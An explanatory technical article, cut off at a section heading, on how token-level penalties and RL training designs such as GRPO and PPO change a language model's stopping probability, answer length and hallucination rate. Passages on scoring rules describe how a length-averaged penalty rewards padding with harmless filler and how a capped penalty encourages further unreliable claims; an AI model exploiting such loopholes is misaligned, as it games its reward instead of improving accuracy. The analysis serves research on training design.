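# How token-level penalties change when a language model stops writing

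## How a language model stops, and what a token-level penalty is

A language model writes text one token, or small piece, at a time. It ends an answer by producing a stop token, which readers never see. A token-level penalty is a deduction that developers apply to particular words or phrases, such as a false claim or an overused expression, rather than to the whole answer. The model divides probability among the stop token and all other tokens, so a penalty on words can change how long answers are. If answers get longer and the added text goes beyond what the model reliably knows, the penalty can also change how accurate they are.

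### From scores to the next token

The pieces are called tokens. Most common words are a single token, and rarer words split into several. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026). The model uses the prompt and whatever it has already written to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

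probability of token v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The stop token, also called the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, is one entry in the vocabulary. Chat models use an end-of-turn token in the same role. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes it as "just another candidate token". For example, if only three tokens have scores high enough to matter after a full stop, they might be "It" with 3, the stop token with 2 and "However" with 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives "It" a probability of 67%, the stop token 24% and "However" 9%. The probability of stopping therefore depends on the other tokens' scores as well as the stop token's own, so changing the score of "It" would change it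 too.

Training sets the scores by raising the probability of each token that actually came next in the example texts, including the stop token at the end of each text. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives an example with two training texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model that fits both must give the stop token a substantial probability after "boy" and a much lower one once the comma has appeared. In practice, training can make the stop token too likely or too unlikely. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captioning, describes earlier work in which translation models gave too much probability to short outputs, while captioning models trained on long captions kept writing after covering everything relevant.

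The rule for picking each token also affects when a model stops. Under greedy search, the software always takes the most probable token, so a stop token that ranks second at every position never appears. Choi and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on encyclopedia articles and had it continue passages. Under greedy search, about 27% of the continuations had not ended after 1,000 tokens. When the software instead sampled from the two most probable tokens, or from the four most probable, every continuation ended within that limit.

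### Stopping probability and expected length

Let h_t, the stopping probability, be the probability that the model produces the stop token at position t, given the text so far. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives the same number from the probabilities of whole texts, as the probability that a text ends here given that it begins with the words so far.

The chance that the model is still writing after t positions is the chance that it has passed up every opportunity to stop:

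S_t = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

Expected length is the sum of these chances, starting with a 1 for the first position:

expected length = 1 + S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + …

Each further position adds one to the length only if the model is still writing at that point. The stopping probability varies with the wording, which differs between runs, so when the formulas describe many answers to one prompt, h_t is the average stopping probability at position t over the runs that have reached it.

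If a model stops with probability 0.2 after each sentence, its expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/0.2 = 5 sentences. Halving the stopping probability to 0.1 doubles the expected length to 10 sentences and raises the chance of running past ten sentences from about 11% to 35%.

In actual models, the probability of stopping changes over the course of an answer. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 user prompts 200 times. The standard deviation of a prompt's answer lengths was typically about 15% of their mean, whereas a constant stopping probability would make it about as large as the mean. For one prompt with an average answer of 1,946 tokens, the stopping probability stayed near zero for most of the answer, then climbed over roughly 350 tokens to nearly one.

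With a ramp like that, halving the stopping probability makes the answer much less than twice as long. A model that never stops in its first eight sentences, then stops with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 after sentences nine to thirteen, averages 10.5 sentences. Halving each probability, and keeping it at 0.5 after sentence thirteen, raises the average only to 11.7.

Studies disagree on how steep the ramp generally is. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a far wider spread in answer length for 1,000 chatbot prompts with 100 answers each, with a standard deviation that on average slightly exceeded the mean. Even there, the length distribution implied by a constant stopping probability fitted only about a tenth of the prompts. The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since Shi and colleagues found unusually wide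 spreads for open-ended questions and narrow ones for tightly specified tasks. The same fall in stopping probability could then add a sentence to one answer and several paragraphs to another.

### Where in a text a model can stop

Within a sentence, the stopping probability is usually close to zero. It rises at points where the text could reasonably end. When Choi and colleagues plotted it token by token for GPT-2, it moved up and down at such points, for instance after full stops. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) groups the stopping probability by the part of speech of the preceding token, for several models that take images as well as text. A high stopping probability followed punctuation and other structural cues more often than it followed content words. The scheduling study gives an example from computer code, where the stopping probability stays very low between the opening and closing braces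 of a data object because an object without its closing brace is broken.

What a model will do next appears to be especially open after a paragraph break. *Oops, Wait* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The token "Wait", which often announces a change of course, had an average probability of 15.4% just after a paragraph break, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. These figures concern changes of direction, not endings, but they suggest that the model tends to make large choices at paragraph breaks. Some designs use separate tokens for the end of a paragraph and the end of the text, as in the GPT-2 model described in *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020).

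This matters for penalties because they tend to target short spans (runs of consecutive tokens). *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 unsupported spans in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with such errors marked. The median span was 5 tokens long, and only 9.2% were longer than 20. A penalty on such a short span will often fall mid-sentence, where the model was unlikely to stop anyway. Any effect on length must then occur at a later sentence end, either because the preceding text has changed or because training has altered the model.

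### Finished answers, finished reasoning and cut-offs

A language model ends its answer with a stop token after the final sentence. A reasoning model also has an earlier ending, where it finishes its intermediate steps and begins the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer at once. The forced answer changed over the course of the reasoning on only 32% of questions. Simple rules that halted the reasoning once the answer had settled saved 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%. A penalty could therefore lengthen the reasoning without lengthening the visible answer, and a study that counts all tokens together would miss the difference.

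Words in the middle of the reasoning also carry information about how much text is still to come. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted a linear formula that estimates the remaining length from a model's internal activations. At a retraction such as "Wait", the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 in the baseline. A penalty that makes "Wait" rarer might therefore shorten the output without acting directly on the stop token.

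Truncation occurs when a length limit cuts the answer off before the model has produced a stop token. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives programmers separate labels for normal stopping and truncation. In its *stop reasons*, "end_turn" means that the model finished normally and "max_tokens" means that the response hit its limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* also counts a response as truncated if it fills the model's entire context window, the maximum text the model can handle at once.

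Counting cut-off answers as finished ones can hide much of an effect on length. The model described earlier, which stops with probability 0.2 after each sentence, writes 5 sentences on average. Lowering that probability to 0.1 doubles the average to 10. With a limit of ten sentences, the recorded averages are 4.5 and 6.5, a rise of only 46%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) handles the problem with a method from survival statistics, which treats a run that reaches the limit only as evidence that the answer was still going at that point.

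### Four places to apply a penalty

Developers can apply a token-level penalty while the model is writing by lowering chosen logits just before the softmax. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so removing the penalty restores the original scores. For example, an operator who wants the model to use "delve" less often might subtract 2 from the word's score at every position. Repetition penalties similarly lower the scores of words already in the text.

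Trainers can also add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss is low when the model gives high probability to the next token of a good example. If a practice answer contains a wrong birth year, a trainer can add a term that grows with the probability of that year, so that training lowers that probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system assigns rewards, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Many systems give one score to the whole answer. A token-level penalty instead applies to specific tokens. For example, a fact-checking program might deduct a point at the tokens of each claim it marks as false, without penalizing the surrounding sentences.

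Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A developer could target a specific span of text by pairing two biographies that are identical except for one invented prize, marking the version with the prize as rejected, and computing the loss only on the tokens that differ.

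The loss, the reward and the preference pairs all change the model's weights. The model uses the same weights to score every token in every context, so training against an invented prize can also change the stopping probability in an answer that mentions no prize.

### A claim with three links

The suspicion is that penalising particular words or spans makes a model less likely to stop, that its answers then grow longer, and that the extra text falls in a low-knowledge region, where the model has no reliable information left and its next claim is likely to be false. Suppose a model knows four facts about a minor painter and usually stops after giving them. Training against false claims happens to lower its stopping probability at that point from 0.6 to 0.3. The model then goes on more often to the painter's pupils and exhibitions, about which it knows next to nothing, so a penalty meant to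 remove errors adds some. No known study measures all three steps in one experiment, so the evidence for each comes from separate work on different models.

Any of these links can fail on its own. For example, a penalty may leave the stopping probability unchanged or even raise it. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of automatic X-ray reports, found that extra training weight on disease terms improved the content but did not reliably teach the model where to end a report, while training on the stop token did. The experiment encouraged words, whereas a penalty discourages them, so it bears on penalties only by analogy.

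A lower stopping probability may add almost no length if the drop occurs mid-sentence or where the probability is rising steeply. Answers can also get longer because their sentences do, even if the stopping probability at each sentence end stays the same. Longer answers are not necessarily less accurate. If a model stopped too early before the penalty, the added text may contain facts the model reliably gets right, or an example that makes no new factual claim.

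## What probability and reward arithmetic predict about stopping

The softmax formula determines how a penalty changes the probability of stopping at any one position. Simple reward calculations show when a well-trained model would get more reward by ending its answer. Together they predict that some penalties lengthen answers and others shorten them.

### Lowering scores while the model writes

Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and would stop there with probability p. The software subtracts λ from the logits of a set of other tokens that together hold probability m. This multiplies each of their exponentials by e^−λ, so the softmax total falls to 1 − m(1 − e^−λ) times its former value. The stopping probability becomes p / (1 − m(1 − e^−λ)).

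stop token outside the set: p / (1 − m(1 − e^−λ))

stop token inside the set: p × e^−λ / (1 − m(1 − e^−λ))

The first expression is always larger than p, and the second is always smaller unless the set covers the whole vocabulary, in which case the penalty cancels out.

With p = 0.2 and λ = 1, penalising other tokens that hold 30% of the probability raises the stopping probability from 0.2 to about 0.25. If the probabilities are the same after every sentence, average length falls from 5 sentences to about 4. Penalising only the stop token lowers the stopping probability to about 0.08 and raises average length to about 12 sentences. Penalising ordinary words during writing therefore makes stopping more likely, which contradicts the claim's first link.

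Penalizing other words has a limited effect on stopping. If the stop token has probability 0.2 and the penalized words together have 0.3, banning those words outright, which is equivalent to an infinite λ, raises the stopping probability only to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The effect is much smaller for most unwanted words because they are rarely likely at points where the model might stop. "Delve," for example, seldom begins a sentence. If its probability at a sentence end is 0.001, a penalty of 1 raises the stopping probability from 0.2 to 0.2001. Penalties on sentence openers such as "Additionally" should have more effect.

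Greedy search always takes the top token, so a modest change in the stopping probability can determine whether the text stops. In the earlier example, "It" had a score of 3, the stop token 2 and "However" 1. Subtracting 2 from "It" raises the stopping probability from 24% to 58%. The stop token is now the top token, so greedy search goes from never stopping there to always stopping there.

All these figures hold the preceding text fixed. In practice, a penalty changes the wording, which can change what the model writes next. The model may also need three words to replace one it avoids, which lengthens the sentence.

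### Training against a single token

Training changes the weights, so lost probability is no longer shared out in the same way. A common penalty of this kind is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced to reduce repetition. Under greedy search, 43% of the short word sequences in their standard model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For a token c that the trainer wants to discourage, the loss is

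unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p_c)

where p_c is the token's current probability. The loss is zero when p_c is zero and grows without limit as p_c approaches one.

The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each logit, and training moves the logits the opposite way. Raising c's own logit changes p_c at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c), and raising the logit of another token i changes it at a rate of −p_c × p_i. Dividing both by 1 − p_c gives the result of one training step of size η:

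logit of c falls by η × p_c

logit of every other token i rises by η × p_c × p_i / (1 − p_c)

A negative reward in reinforcement learning produces nearly the same step. If the model writes c and receives a penalty of size r, training lowers the logarithm of p_c in proportion to r:

logit of c falls by η × r × (1 − p_c)

logit of every other token i rises by η × r × p_i

Setting r to p_c/(1 − p_c) makes this step identical to the unlikelihood step, so the two penalties act in the same direction and differ only in strength. Unlikelihood has the most effect on tokens the model considers likely, while a fixed negative reward has more effect, each time it applies, on tokens the model considers unlikely.

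Under both penalties, the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to the probability they already have. Because the softmax raises e to the power of each logit, likely tokens gain a larger percentage than unlikely ones, and unlikely ones can lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), shows that a single step is guaranteed to lower the penalised token's probability and raise that of the most likely other token. The effect is stronger when the penalised token was already improbable.

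The same formulas give an exact condition for the stop token. For a small step, the stopping probability rises only if

p + p_c > sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens

The sum on the right is large when one token has most of the probability. If that token is a word that continues the text, penalizing a third word can make stopping less likely. In the table below, the most likely next word starts with a probability of 60% and the stop token with 20%. Both penalties subtract 0.9 from the unwanted word's logit, but the training step also raises the other logits. The step is much larger than a real training step so that the change is visible.

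| Token | Before | After a writing-time penalty | After a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite next word | 60% | 64% | 74% |
| Stop token | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Unwanted word | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Ten other words together | 10% | 11% | 7% |

If the stop token had started at 60% and the most likely word at 20%, the training step would have raised the stopping probability to 74%. Training against words can therefore strengthen whichever option, stopping or continuing, is already more likely at a sentence end. This makes the model stop less often in the middle of an answer, where continuing is more likely, and more often near the natural end.

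The derivation assumes that training changes only the model's last layer and leaves its internal representation of the text fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplification and notes that several effects seen under it also appear when developers train real language models. In a real model, training also changes the representation, and the probabilities of tokens that the model represents similarly tend to rise or fall together. A penalty could therefore lower the stop token's probability along with the target's, or raise it.

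In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) applied preference training to small models, using a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" gained instead. They call a fall in the preferred answer's own probability likelihood displacement. The training loss permits this because it requires only that the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widen. In their analysis, which words gain most depends on the vectors the model uses to score each token. The biggest gains go to words whose vectors align with the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors. Current probabilities alone therefore can't predict which words will gain. None of these experiments tracked the stop token.

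The prediction also changes under a common training recipe, used by Welleck and colleagues, that combines unlikelihood with the usual loss. The usual loss raises the true next token's logit and lowers all the others. With equal weights on the two losses, the logit of a token that is neither the penalized token nor the true next one rises only when the penalized token's probability exceeds one half. If the example text continues after a full stop, the combined loss will therefore usually lower the stop token's logit there.

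Preference training raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. When both tokens follow exactly the same text, the changes to all other logits cancel. The probability of stopping then falls slightly if the preferred token was the more likely of the two and rises slightly if it was the less likely. Once the two answers diverge, the changes no longer cancel because later tokens follow different text. In a test in Ren's thesis with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, training on paired positive and negative sequences still concentrated probability on a few favoured tokens.

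### How a penalty in mid-sentence can reach the stop token

Because a model almost never stops within a phrase, a penalty there can change length only through a later or earlier sentence end.

Penalising a word inside a phrase can affect stopping at the end of a sentence, and one way is through the weights the model uses at both points. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that the strength of this effect depends on how similarly the model represents the text at the two points. Inside the phrase, the stop token has almost no probability, so the squeezing effect barely raises its logit and mainly raises those of likely words. At the sentence end, stopping becomes less likely if those words are also plausible there, but more likely if the penalised word is itself a strong competitor to the stop token. The arithmetic therefore doesn't predict in general whether a penalty makes stopping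 more or less likely.

The penalty may also affect stopping by changing what the model writes. A biography that omits an invented prize might go straight to its subject's death, after which stopping is likely, but one that replaces the prize with a vague sentence might continue for another paragraph.

Reinforcement learning links penalties to stopping more directly, because it adjusts earlier choices according to later rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard derivation, in which each token's update depends on the total reward from that token onwards, minus the average the model could expect at that point. Suppose a model stops after a sentence with probability 0.2 and receives no further reward. Otherwise it continues and loses 0.5 on average through false claims. Its expected reward is −0.4, so stopping is 0.4 better than average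 and continuing is 0.1 worse. Training therefore raises the probability of stopping, even though the penalty fell on words in the next sentence.

An unlikelihood loss on the false words does not penalize the earlier tokens that led to them. It trains the model to write something else once it has begun the claim, whereas reinforcement learning can also train it not to begin. Penalizing the same factual error could therefore make answers longer with an unlikelihood loss but shorter with reinforcement learning.

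The choice of which tokens to penalise also matters. If a trainer marks a whole false sentence, the span includes the full stop, and training makes the model less likely to end the sentence. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negative Self-Distillation* that plain unlikelihood penalises tokens especially heavily when the model is confident about them, as with punctuation. Their method penalises a token only if a prompt for careless reasoning makes it more likely, and replaces the loss with 1/(2 − p_c), whose gradient on the logit falls to zero as p_c approaches one. This filter should leave unpenalised most full stops and paragraph breaks, where the model either stops or continues.

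### When another claim is worth making

A whole answer can be treated as a series of choices between making another claim and stopping. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs λ and stopping earns 0. If the next claim has probability q of being true, making it has an expected value of q − (1 − q)λ. This is positive when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The table shows how many claims a model should make before stopping if its successive claims have chances of 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30 of being true.

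| Cost of a false claim (λ) | Minimum chance of truth | Claims made | Expected true claims | Expected share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 6 | 4.07 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 3.32 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.67 | 89% |

With a heavier penalty, the model writes a shorter and more accurate answer but leaves out some true information. Only the ratio of penalty to reward matters, so doubling both leaves the answer unchanged.

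This calculation assumes that stopping ends all further reward. Practical systems often work that way. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats a text containing the stop token as a state the model cannot leave, and gives the reward there. The calculation also assumes that each successive claim is less likely to be correct, which accuracy measurements support. If a claim with a 0.45 chance of being correct had to precede one with a 0.90 chance, making both would be worthwhile at λ = 1, because the expected loss of 0.1 on the first is smaller than the expected gain of 0.8 on the second, though a model that could leave out the first claim would do better still.

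A more demanding assumption is that the model can tell its strong claims from its weak ones. If it could not, and could not even learn that later claims are less likely to be true, it would give every claim the average 68% chance of being true. It would then make all six claims at λ = 1 and none at λ = 4, so training at λ = 4 would remove reliable claims along with doubtful ones.

The arithmetic describes where training leads if it succeeds completely, but doesn't guarantee how it gets there. Early in training, a penalty may suppress particular false statements before the language model learns to stop ahead of them, and squeezing may meanwhile push probability into other statements.

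### Small changes in the scoring rule

If training penalises false claims but doesn't reward true ones, every claim with any chance of error has a negative expected value, so the best policy is to stop at once. With a penalty of λ per false claim, even a claim that is 95% likely to be true loses 0.05λ on average. Developers who use such a penalty also need to reward useful content or constrain the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

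Averaging the penalty over length has the opposite effect, because adding harmless sentences improves the score. Suppose the score is minus the number of false sentences divided by the total number of sentences. An answer with one false sentence out of four scores −0.25. Adding four harmless sentences, such as "Art can be understood in many ways", raises the score to −0.125 without correcting anything. Under the original rule, which adds up points, each of those sentences would have scored zero.

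When the average also includes the reward for true claims, filler raises a negative average and lowers a positive one. For example, three true claims and one false one average 0.5 at λ = 1, and adding four neutral sentences lowers the average to 0.25. The model in the table would do best to stop after its first claim, because each later claim lowers the expected average.

A cap on the penalty can leave later errors unpenalized. Suppose a model loses 4 points for its first false claim and none for later ones. With the same six probabilities of truth, a model that has made no errors should still stop after three claims. If it has made one, and can tell that it has, it should continue through all six because it can't lose any more points. The chance of at least one error in the first three claims is 30%, so the average length rises from 3 claims to about 3.9, and all the added claims come from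 the least reliable half of the list.

A separate penalty for length moves the threshold the other way. If every claim also subtracts c points, continuing raises the expected score only while q exceeds (λ + c)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, a penalty of 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and shortens the answer from four claims to three. Experiments that reward or penalize the model for every token test this prediction directly.

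Some systems include a per-token penalty without intending to control length. This KL penalty lowers the reward when the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference model. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the penalty's expected contribution at each token is zero or negative, so the sum tends to lower the reward of longer answers. The study added a length bonus to offset this. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) warn that an explicit penalty per step can lead a model to end its answer before it has solved the problem.

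### Dividing by length in GRPO

The way a training program converts an answer's score into updates for its tokens can favour longer answers, even when the score doesn't depend on length.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. In the original formula, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, divided by the number of tokens in that answer.

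A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gives each token a weight of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues identify a resulting bias in which training suppresses long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones, which receive more reinforcement per token.

Suppose a model stops after 100 tokens half the time and after 200 tokens otherwise, and both responses are wrong and get an advantage of −1. When the model stops early, training lowers the stop token's logit at position 100 by 0.5/100 = 0.005. When it continues, training makes continuing less likely, which raises the same logit by 0.5/200 = 0.0025. On average the logit falls, so stopping there becomes less likely. Without dividing by length, the two changes would cancel, as they should when both lengths earn the same reward.

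Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's own length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They derive it from the expected reward, which training is supposed to increase and whose exact gradient doesn't involve dividing by answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with both versions. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward began to improve more slowly, whereas their length levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Incorrect answers on the test questions were also substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Length still rose along with reward early in training under both methods, so the bias accounts for only part of the growth.

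*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that removing the division by answer length multiplies the loss by roughly that length. Dividing by a constant instead, as Liu and colleagues recommend, largely answers this objection because it keeps the updates small without making them depend on each answer's length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers further evidence that negative examples contribute to length. Training with a method simpler than GRPO produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise predicts that GRPO should favour longer outputs when trained only on wrong answers and shorter outputs when trained only on correct ones.

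In ordinary GRPO the two tendencies work against each other. The positive and negative advantages have totals of equal size for any mixture of right and wrong answers. If one of eight answers is right, for example, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this balance keeps the length bias in GRPO modest, and finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that weights updates by the likelihood of the whole answer. The net direction of the bias depends on how much lengths vary among the wrong answers compared with the right ones. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

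Liu and colleagues note that their analysis also covers rewards given partway through an answer, so it applies to token-level penalties. If the training code divides by answer length, a one-point penalty on a false claim has a tenth as much weight in a 1,000-token answer as in a 100-token one. This has the same effect as the averaged penalty in the claim-by-claim example, but it comes from the training code rather than the scoring rule.

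### Why negative rewards in PPO may favour longer answers

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. A token receives credit if the prediction rises after it and blame if the prediction falls. It also receives credit or blame for later changes, multiplied by a factor d (usually written λ in papers) for every token in between. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* sets this factor to 0.95.

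Fatemi and colleagues consider an answer that receives its only reward at the end. They assume that the predicted reward barely changes from one token to the next, and that it lies closer to zero than the true reward. A negative reward then arrives as an unpleasant surprise at the stop token. Let R be the size of that surprise, with a minus sign if the outcome is worse than predicted, and T the number of tokens. If d is below one and the program averages the loss over tokens, the loss for a long answer is approximately

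average loss = −R / (T × (1 − d))

With R = −1 and d = 0.95, a wrong answer has a loss of about 0.2 if it is 100 tokens long and about 0.02 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that negative rewards favour longer answers. With a positive reward, the signs reverse and shorter answers have the lower loss.

The formula follows from the assumptions, but a lower loss doesn't by itself mean that training makes answers longer. Once the model has written an answer, its length is fixed, and the update changes only the probabilities of its tokens. When d equals 1, the main part of the formula doesn't depend on length, but dividing by length still lowers the stopping probability in the example with 100 and 200 tokens.

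Calculating how much of the penalty reaches each token gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the model either stops now or writes 100 more tokens, and is wrong either way. If it stops, the stop token receives the full difference between the actual and expected reward. If it continues, that difference arises 100 tokens later and is multiplied by 0.95 for each token in between, so only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, reaches the choice to continue. Training therefore discourages stopping much more than continuing, even without dividing by length. With a positive reward, the stop token receives most of the credit instead, so answers should get shorter.

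This argument depends on the prediction network being wrong. If it correctly predicted a reward of −1 throughout, the outcome would match the prediction and the push would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that we should expect errors because the network's predictions start near zero and a penalty on rapid change slows their adjustment. Averaging over tokens adds to the effect in programs that do it. The original PPO formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined.

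Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, in GRPO, lowering the probability of the final stop token in an answer with a negative advantage reduces that answer's loss. However, the proof considers one answer at a time, and the same reasoning applies to every other token in that answer. Penalties on longer wrong answers in the group lower the probability of continuing. As in the earlier example, the two effects cancel when answers of different lengths earn equal rewards and the program doesn't divide the loss by length.

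Their results fit the prediction for positive rewards. They used PPO to train two reasoning models on eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve. Across four test sets, the smaller model's average answer length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The larger model's average length fell from 5,249 tokens to 3,149, with accuracy nearly unchanged. The reward may also have shortened answers more directly, since an answer that reached the length limit before giving a result in the required format would have received the lowest score, −1.

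Answers can also get shorter when a model keeps failing. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, its answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer in a group was wrong, so none was worse than average and every advantage was zero. Only the KL penalty still influenced training, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter answers incurred a smaller penalty.

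The table collects the predictions. Each applies on its own, so a real training run that combines several designs could move in either direction.

| Design | Predicted length | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-time penalty on ordinary words | Shorter, often by very little | The words compete with the stop token at sentence ends |
| Writing-time penalty that includes the stop token | Longer | The penalty does not cover the whole vocabulary equally |
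| Training loss on a word at a sentence end | Longer or shorter | Longer if a continuing word dominates, shorter if the stop token does |
| Training loss on a phrase in mid-sentence | No clear direction | Any effect comes through shared weights or changed text |
| Points for true claims, a heavier charge for false ones | Shorter | The model can tell which claims are doubtful |
| A charge for false claims, nothing for true ones | Much shorter | No other reward for content |
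| Penalty averaged over length | Longer | Harmless filler is available |
| Penalty capped after the first error | Longer after an error | The model can tell that it has made one |
| Charge for every token or claim | Shorter | The charge adds up over the answer |
| GRPO with division by answer length | Longer for wrong answers, shorter for right ones | Lengths vary within the group |
| Dr. GRPO | No preference between equally rewarded lengths | The divisor is the same for all answers |
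| PPO with d below one | Longer for negative rewards, shorter for positive ones | Predicted rewards are too close to zero |

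## Training experiments that change the reward on the stop token

Training against the stop token itself is the most direct way to find out how a lower stopping probability changes an answer. Researchers have done this in several experiments, sometimes by accident. The experiments show how much text a model adds when stopping becomes less likely, and in some cases how accurate that text is. They can't show whether penalising a content span, such as a false claim or an unwanted phrase, would affect stopping, because none of them applied such a penalty.

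### Training captioning models to stop less often

In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained three models that describe images only to make the stop token less likely. Two were versions of BLIP-2, one built on the language model OPT and the other on FlanT5 (called T5 below). The third was PaliGemma. Earlier training on COCO, a collection of photographs with short captions, had left all three writing about ten words per image.

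At each step, the model wrote its own captions for COCO images, and training lowered this loss for each caption:

loss = log(probability of the stop token at the end of the caption)

This has the same effect as a fixed negative reward on the stop token. The loss has no term that rewards accurate or useful words. It also has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it doesn't define a right length. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva ended training when the captions reached 60 tokens, the most that fit in their graphics card's memory.

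They froze the image encoder and the language model, and trained only the bridge, a small component that converts image features into input for the language model. They reasoned that the language model could already write long descriptions and that training on short captions had suppressed this ability.

| Model | Caption length | Object recall | CHAIR (lower is better) | ALOHa (higher is better) |
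|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 43.8 → 60.8 | 2.4 → 7.3 | 0.575 → 0.389 |
| BLIP-2 OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 48.6 → 60.8 | 2.5 → 6.2 | 0.556 → 0.405 |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 54.9 → 57.9 | 3.8 → 4.3 | 0.616 → 0.482 |

Object recall is the percentage of objects in the COCO reference captions that the model also mentions. CHAIR is the percentage of objects the model mentions that are missing from those captions, which count as hallucinations under this metric. ALOHa is another hallucination score.

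All three models wrote longer captions, found more of the objects and made more errors. A rough estimate from the two COCO scores suggests that the added text was less accurate than the original, though most of the objects in it were correct. For every 100 objects in the references, the T5 model went from about 44 correct mentions and 1 false one to about 61 correct and 5 false, so roughly 18% of the additional mentions were false, compared with 2.4% of the original ones. The same calculation gives about 18% for OPT and 13% for PaliGemma.

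CHAIR overstates the error because the references are short. If a caption of a dining room mentions a refrigerator that is visible through the doorway but missing from the references, CHAIR counts it as a hallucination. Longer captions have this problem more often because they mention more objects that the references omit. CHAIR can also miss errors because it recognises only 80 kinds of object and ignores invented colours, positions and actions.

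ALOHa partly avoids these problems. It uses a language model to pick out objects of any kind and compares them with longer reference captions and an object detector's output. ALOHa scores worsened for all three models, including PaliGemma, whose CHAIR score had barely moved, so the rise in errors is probably real and not just a result of short references.

Some of the errors may come from detailed description in general. TinyLLaVA, a model of similar size trained on detailed captions, scored 6.3 on CHAIR and 0.429 on ALOHa, with a recall of 62.8. Suppressing the stop token led to about as many errors as ordinary training on detailed captions.

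The extra text also helped identify images. A retrieval program given only PaliGemma's caption found the right photograph among 1,000 street scenes 59% of the time, up from 27%. However, longer training brought diminishing returns, and Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva report that it increased hallucination and repetition.

### Blocking the stop token without training

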